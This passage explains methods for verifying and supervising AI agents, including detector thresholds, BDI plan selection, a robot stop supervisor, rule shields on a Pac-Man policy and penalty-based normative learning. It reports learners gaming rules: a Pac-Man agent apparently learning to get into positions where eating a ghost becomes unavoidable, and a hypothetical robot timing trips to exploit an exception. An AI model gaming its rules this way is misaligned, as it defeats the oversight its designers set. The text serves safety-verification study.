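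An engineer who wants fewer detours might write the 20-picture rule by accident, by having the robot wait at the door and look again every few seconds until the ward appears empty. If the detector misses people in 3% of pictures and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 20 pictures is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. The detector's accuracy is unchanged, but the robot now acts on the detector's mistakes far more often, even though it still never enters while believing that the ward is occupied.

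The engineer can also use a model checker to prove that the robot takes one picture per trip and acts on it, and so uses the detector the way the hospital tested it. If the robot needs a more complicated routine, the hospital should test the whole routine and count how often the robot ends up entering an occupied ward.

### Choosing the detector's threshold

Conformal prediction, used earlier to set the margin for arrival times, can also limit the miss rate. A detector usually gives each picture a score and reports "occupied" when the score reaches a threshold. The hospital collects 999 pictures of the occupied ward and sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. A new picture of the occupied ward taken in the same conditions is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The probability that it scores below the threshold, and so is missed, is at most 10 in 1,000,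 or 1%.

A shield that blocks the ward whenever the score reaches this threshold would cut the average to 0.2 bumps per 1,000 trips, if missed patients are no likelier than others to get bumped. It would also cause more false alarms. If the robot now treats a quarter of empty wards as occupied, the average trip lengthens from 4.6 to 5.2 minutes. The method works with any detector, though with a poor one the robot would take the corridor on almost every trip. The 1% has the same limits as the earlier margin, so it applies at night only if the pictures were taken at night.

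Physical tests can reveal problems that don't appear in the proof or the pictures. Farrell and colleagues describe a spacecraft that uses a camera to find a place to grip a piece of space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for it, including valid three-dimensional images and collision avoidance. They checked these with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, and with monitors that ran during operation. The monitors detected faults that the engineers had deliberately introduced. Hardware limits interfered with some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

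In the architecture that Luckcuck and colleagues propose for nuclear sites, learned software does only narrow jobs such as classifying images, and a BDI agent makes the decisions. They had not built the system when they described it. If the robot changes course because of an obstacle, it could show its operator the picture, which would help the operator catch false alarms. If the software misses a patient, the robot does not change course, so the operator would have no reason to ask.

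### Plans that come from a language model

The proofs about ETHAN assume that each plan carries the right labels for the concerns it might violate. A language model could write both the plans and the labels, and the proof about plan selection would still hold, because it covers every combination of labels that the model checker tried.

Suppose the language model proposes two routes: the corridor, labelled "arrive late", and one through the ward, which should be labelled "risk bumping a patient". If the model omits the second label, the ward route has no listed concerns, so the agent selects it while fully complying with its ethical policy.

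The agent is also more likely to act on a labelling error when it has more plans to choose from. Suppose the language model suggests ten routes through the ward and has an independent 3% chance of omitting the label from each. The chance that at least one route lacks its label and looks harmless is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%, and the verified rule will rank such a route above the corridor. With 50 suggestions, the chance is 78%. The hospital should therefore measure how often the labels are wrong on the plans the agent selects, since the error rate over all plans could be far lower.

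It would be safer for a short program to do the labelling instead of the language model. The program can compare each proposed route with a map, attach "risk bumping a patient" to any route that enters the ward, and reject plans that contain steps it doesn't recognise. The engineer can then verify the program and the selection rule together, using a model checker that treats the language model as a source of arbitrary plans. The result still depends on the map and the list of concerns. For example, if the language model suggests asking a nurse to carry the medicine, the map would not show which patient the nurse would have to leave.

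*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys the many attempts to build learning into BDI agents and sorts them by the part of the agent that the learned model supports. Agiollo and Omicini note that most BDI systems use plans that a programmer wrote in advance. These plans also make it possible to model check the systems. Agiollo and Omicini see one advantage of learning in letting an agent make decisions without explicit programming, but this would remove the program text that a model checker analyzes. Their six research questions include which systems come with working software, but none covers whether anyone has verified the combined agent.

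Agiollo and Omicini criticise a trend towards agents that dispense with explicit beliefs and goals because a language model seems to manage without them. Losing these would be a practical problem for verification, since a formula such as "the agent does not believe the ward is occupied" must refer to a stored belief. They point out that many language-model agents keep a written description of their surroundings, which another language-processing model could turn into beliefs, though that model would also have a miss rate.

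Engineers can also check a language model's choices directly, as Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb did for small grid tasks. Each result applies only to one model and one way of writing the prompt. Verified selection avoids running the model on every state, but it can't show that the model will ever propose a good plan.

### A verified agent that can stop the robot

Rules can also supervise an unverified controller. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) demonstrate this in *Safe-ROS* with a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear stores. The robot navigates with standard software, which can move it unsafely because its sensors and position estimates are imperfect. The design would supervise a learned decision policy in the same way, although this software isn't one.

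A separate BDI agent has a single plan. When an obstacle comes within 5 cm, the agent sends a stop signal and adds the belief that the robot has stopped. A relay program passes the navigation software's speed commands to the wheels unless it has received a stop signal, in which case it sends a speed of zero.

The researchers used AJPF to prove

□ (B too_close → ◇ B stopped).

They also wrote a model of the relay in Dafny and proved that it sends zero speed when a stop has been requested and otherwise passes commands on unchanged.

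Both proofs are narrower than they may appear. The agent's own plan adds the belief "stopped", so the formula can be true while the wheels are still turning. The formula also sets no deadline, and a robot moving at half a metre per second covers 5 cm in a tenth of a second. The paper's extract from the model checker's environment supplies only the belief "stopped", not "too close". If the full environment didn't supply "too close" either, the property would hold trivially, so a reviewer should check the full environment first.

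The relay on the robot is a Python program, and the Dafny proof is about a separate model of it. In the model, the robot stays still until a message cancels the stop. Benjumea and colleagues say the real relay lets the robot move again once no new stop signals arrive. The proof therefore doesn't cover the real relay's restart, which a lost message might trigger too early.

In simulation, the safety agent stopped the robot so often that the researchers changed the navigation settings, and it still intervened several times afterwards. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels into the robot's way, and the robot stopped every time. They demonstrated the complete route from a written requirement to a tested robot, but they acknowledge that a hardware cut-off could do the same job. They also warn that a robot may stop in a dangerous place, and that they have proved nothing about the safety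 of the whole system. They leave harder tasks for the safety agent, such as guiding the robot back to a door, to future work.

### A rule layer that filters every action

In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues supervise a learned decision policy more closely. Their agent plays Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats food pellets and avoids two ghosts. After eating a power pellet, the player can eat the ghosts for extra points, but the researchers added a rule that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.

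Before each move, a theorem prover works out which actions the rules forbid. It uses a logic of obligations in which stronger rules can override weaker ones. The learned policy then picks the best of the remaining actions. If the rules forbid every action, the system offers the policy whichever would break the fewest rules. The theorem prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average to find the permitted actions.

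Neufeld and colleagues proved that, whenever the supervisor returns a list of permitted actions, none of them breaks a rule. They also proved that the rule against eating ghosts can become impossible to obey only when two ghosts trap Pac-Man in a passage or one ghost traps it in a dead end. The table shows the results of 1,000 games for each set of rules.

| Rules | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
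|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Don't eat ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| Also avoid the power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Also avoid the areas around the power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The rule against eating ghosts cut the number eaten by about 98% without reducing the share of games won. The stricter rules eliminated the violations, but Pac-Man played much worse. In the last row, it cannot win because some of the food lies in the forbidden areas. In the row above, it could win in principle, but its learned policy doesn't take the supervisor into account. When the supervisor blocks the best move, the next best may be to stand still, and Pac-Man can stay stuck until a ghost catches it.

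The supervisor is also only as reliable as its model of the game. In one test, Pac-Man was allowed to eat orange ghosts but not blue ones. It ate a blue ghost when both moved onto a power pellet at the same moment. The move broke no rule when the supervisor approved it, because the game made the ghost edible only afterwards.

Another test shows how a learner can undermine a rule that allows exceptions. Neufeld and colleagues let Pac-Man eat ghosts freely for the rest of a game once it had broken the rule. It ate 97 ghosts in 1,000 games, compared with 43 under the plain rule, and broke the rule more often. The researchers think the extra reward taught the learner to get into positions where eating a ghost was unavoidable. They suggest withholding the reward for anything that follows from a violation.

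The delivery robot could learn a similar trick. It is allowed to use the ward when the corridor is closed, so a learner rewarded for speed might time its departures for when the cleaners have closed the corridor. Every trip would obey the rules, but the ward would get much more traffic than the hospital intended.

### Training the rules into the policy

The alternative is to make the rules part of what the agent learns. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, give each rule a small automaton that detects violations as the agent acts, and subtract a penalty for each violation. An earlier method rewarded compliance instead. According to AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a summary for general readers, an agent rewarded this way may prolong its journey to collect the reward, because a driver obeys "stop if pedestrians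 are waiting" whenever no pedestrians are there.

The user ranks the rules, and an algorithm calculates the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking. Fixed penalties suit a ranking better than they suit a limit on the average, because each penalty only has to be large enough. The main theorem states that an optimal decision policy under these penalties minimizes the expected, discounted number of violations, starting with the highest-ranked rule.

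In one test, a merchant on a small grid had to reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, avoid dangerous areas. The merchant crossed the dangerous area that blocked the only way to the market but avoided another, although the route through it offered more goods. Calculating the two penalties took about 2.5 hours and used up to 256 GB of memory.

The theorem applies only if the agent learns optimal behaviour, and it has the weaknesses of discounted averages described earlier.

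In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) use neural networks instead and give up calculating exact penalties. They try 100 combinations of penalties for each set of rules and keep the one that scores best in tests. They also loosen the strict ranking, because under it a self-driving car that must above all avoid collisions would stay in the garage.

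Agents trained with PPO, one of their learning algorithms, broke the rule against eating ghosts 0.0048 times per game, compared with 3.6 times without the rule. This rate was measured over 20 trained policies, with 10,000 games for each, and no theorem guarantees it. It isn't comparable with the supervisor's 0.043 because the mazes differ. When rules conflict, the result depends heavily on the algorithm. The researchers added a higher-priority rule that Pac-Man must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. PPO agents broke this rule in about 4% of games and won 82% of all games. Agents trained with DQN, another common algorithm, broke it in 41% and won only 18%.

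Some of these agents learned from images of the game, but they still received the state of each rule's automaton as a separate input. The method also assumes correct information about what is true at each moment, such as whether Pac-Man has just eaten a ghost. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that object detection could supply this information. A trained policy would then depend on the detector's miss rate, as the verified robot at the ward door does.

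### Proving something about the network itself

Testing gives a rate, but engineers can sometimes prove a property of a neural network for every input in a range. Most such methods deal with networks built from units that output 0 when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Suppose a tiny network sets the robot's speed v, in metres per second, from the distance x to the nearest person, in metres:

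h₁ = max(0, x − 1),  h₂ = max(0, x − 3),  v = 0.5 h₁ − 0.5 h₂.

To prove that the robot never exceeds 1 metre per second for any x between 0 and 4, the engineer could first bound each unit separately. Since h₁ is at most 3 and h₂ is at least 0, v is at most 1.5. This bound is valid but too loose to prove the limit, because the two units can't reach those values at the same x.

The engineer therefore splits the problem by which units are on. With both off, v is 0. With only h₁ on, x is at most 3, so v is at most 1. With both on, v is 1. The property holds for every distance between 0 and 4.

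Each extra unit in a neural network can double the number of cases. A standard benchmark is a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each has 5 inputs and 300 units, so there are 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification tools can solve such problems because simple bounds rule out most of the combinations. They can also handle some image classifiers with millions of weights, but there they usually prove only that tiny changes to one particular picture don't change the answer.

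A result about one picture doesn't help the hospital much. A requirement such as "slow down near people" is easy to write as a formula when the input is a distance. But nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly the pictures that show a patient, so nobody can prove that a detector finds every patient. The hospital has to measure how often the detector misses patients, though it can try to verify the small network that sets the speed.

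Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that uses sonar to follow a pipe or cable, without GPS and in ocean currents that push it around. Engineers verified properties of the networks that divide the sonar image into regions. They also verified parts of the complete control loop, and added simulation, monitors and a structured safety argument that connects the evidence.

### Formal checks during training

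Every method so far checks or constrains an agent that already exists or has a fixed task. Drechsler and Plump propose Formal Raising, which would use formal rules throughout an AI system's development. It builds on a recent suggestion that language models should learn values from the start of training, along with their other abilities. A program would compare possible actions using a ranked list of ethical properties. Developers would use the results to produce training examples, shape the training objective, filter actions and select difficult cases for further training.

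Drechsler and Plump have implemented the comparison of actions in C and worked through five examples, but they haven't used it to train a model. The comparison is close to ETHAN's. The main addition is a class of hard rules, such as one against discrimination, which no other consideration can override when some available action breaks no hard rule.

The program relies on something else to classify the actions it compares. For example, an assistant can recommend a decision either by misleading emotional pressure or by presenting the facts and letting the user choose. The program prefers presenting the facts, but only if something has already marked the emotional pressure as manipulation. Drechsler and Plump state that a wrong classification may lead the program to a wrong decision. Recognising manipulation in a conversation is probably harder than recognising a patient in a ward, and people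 will disagree about more of the test cases.

The guarantee also depends on when the program runs. If it checks each action just before the agent takes it, the guarantee covers the agent's actions but depends on the classification. If it only helps produce training examples, the guarantee covers only those examples, and a model trained on them can still break the rules, as the PPO agents still ate a forbidden ghost about once in 200 games. Drechsler and Plump think it is unrealistic to verify the inside of a large language model with current techniques, and recommend verifying the parts around it, such as its use of tools and memory.

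Even Drechsler and Plump's sample rules need validation. One is supposed to make the system respond within a short window after it detects a threat to life. They write it in the style of PSL, a standard language for hardware requirements, with the operator next_a, which requires the response at every step of the window. The operator next_e would require it at least once. A system that helped immediately and then finished would therefore break the rule. They call the formula illustrative, but a developer who used it to label training examples would mark some good responses as violations.

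Researchers could test Formal Raising by training two copies of a model on the same cases, one with labels from the program and one with labels from people, and comparing how often each breaks the rules in new situations. Drechsler and Plump also want only authenticated teachers to be able to change the priorities, and no untrusted input to alter the rules. These are requirements on ordinary software, so engineers can verify them without such an experiment or any knowledge of what the model has learned.
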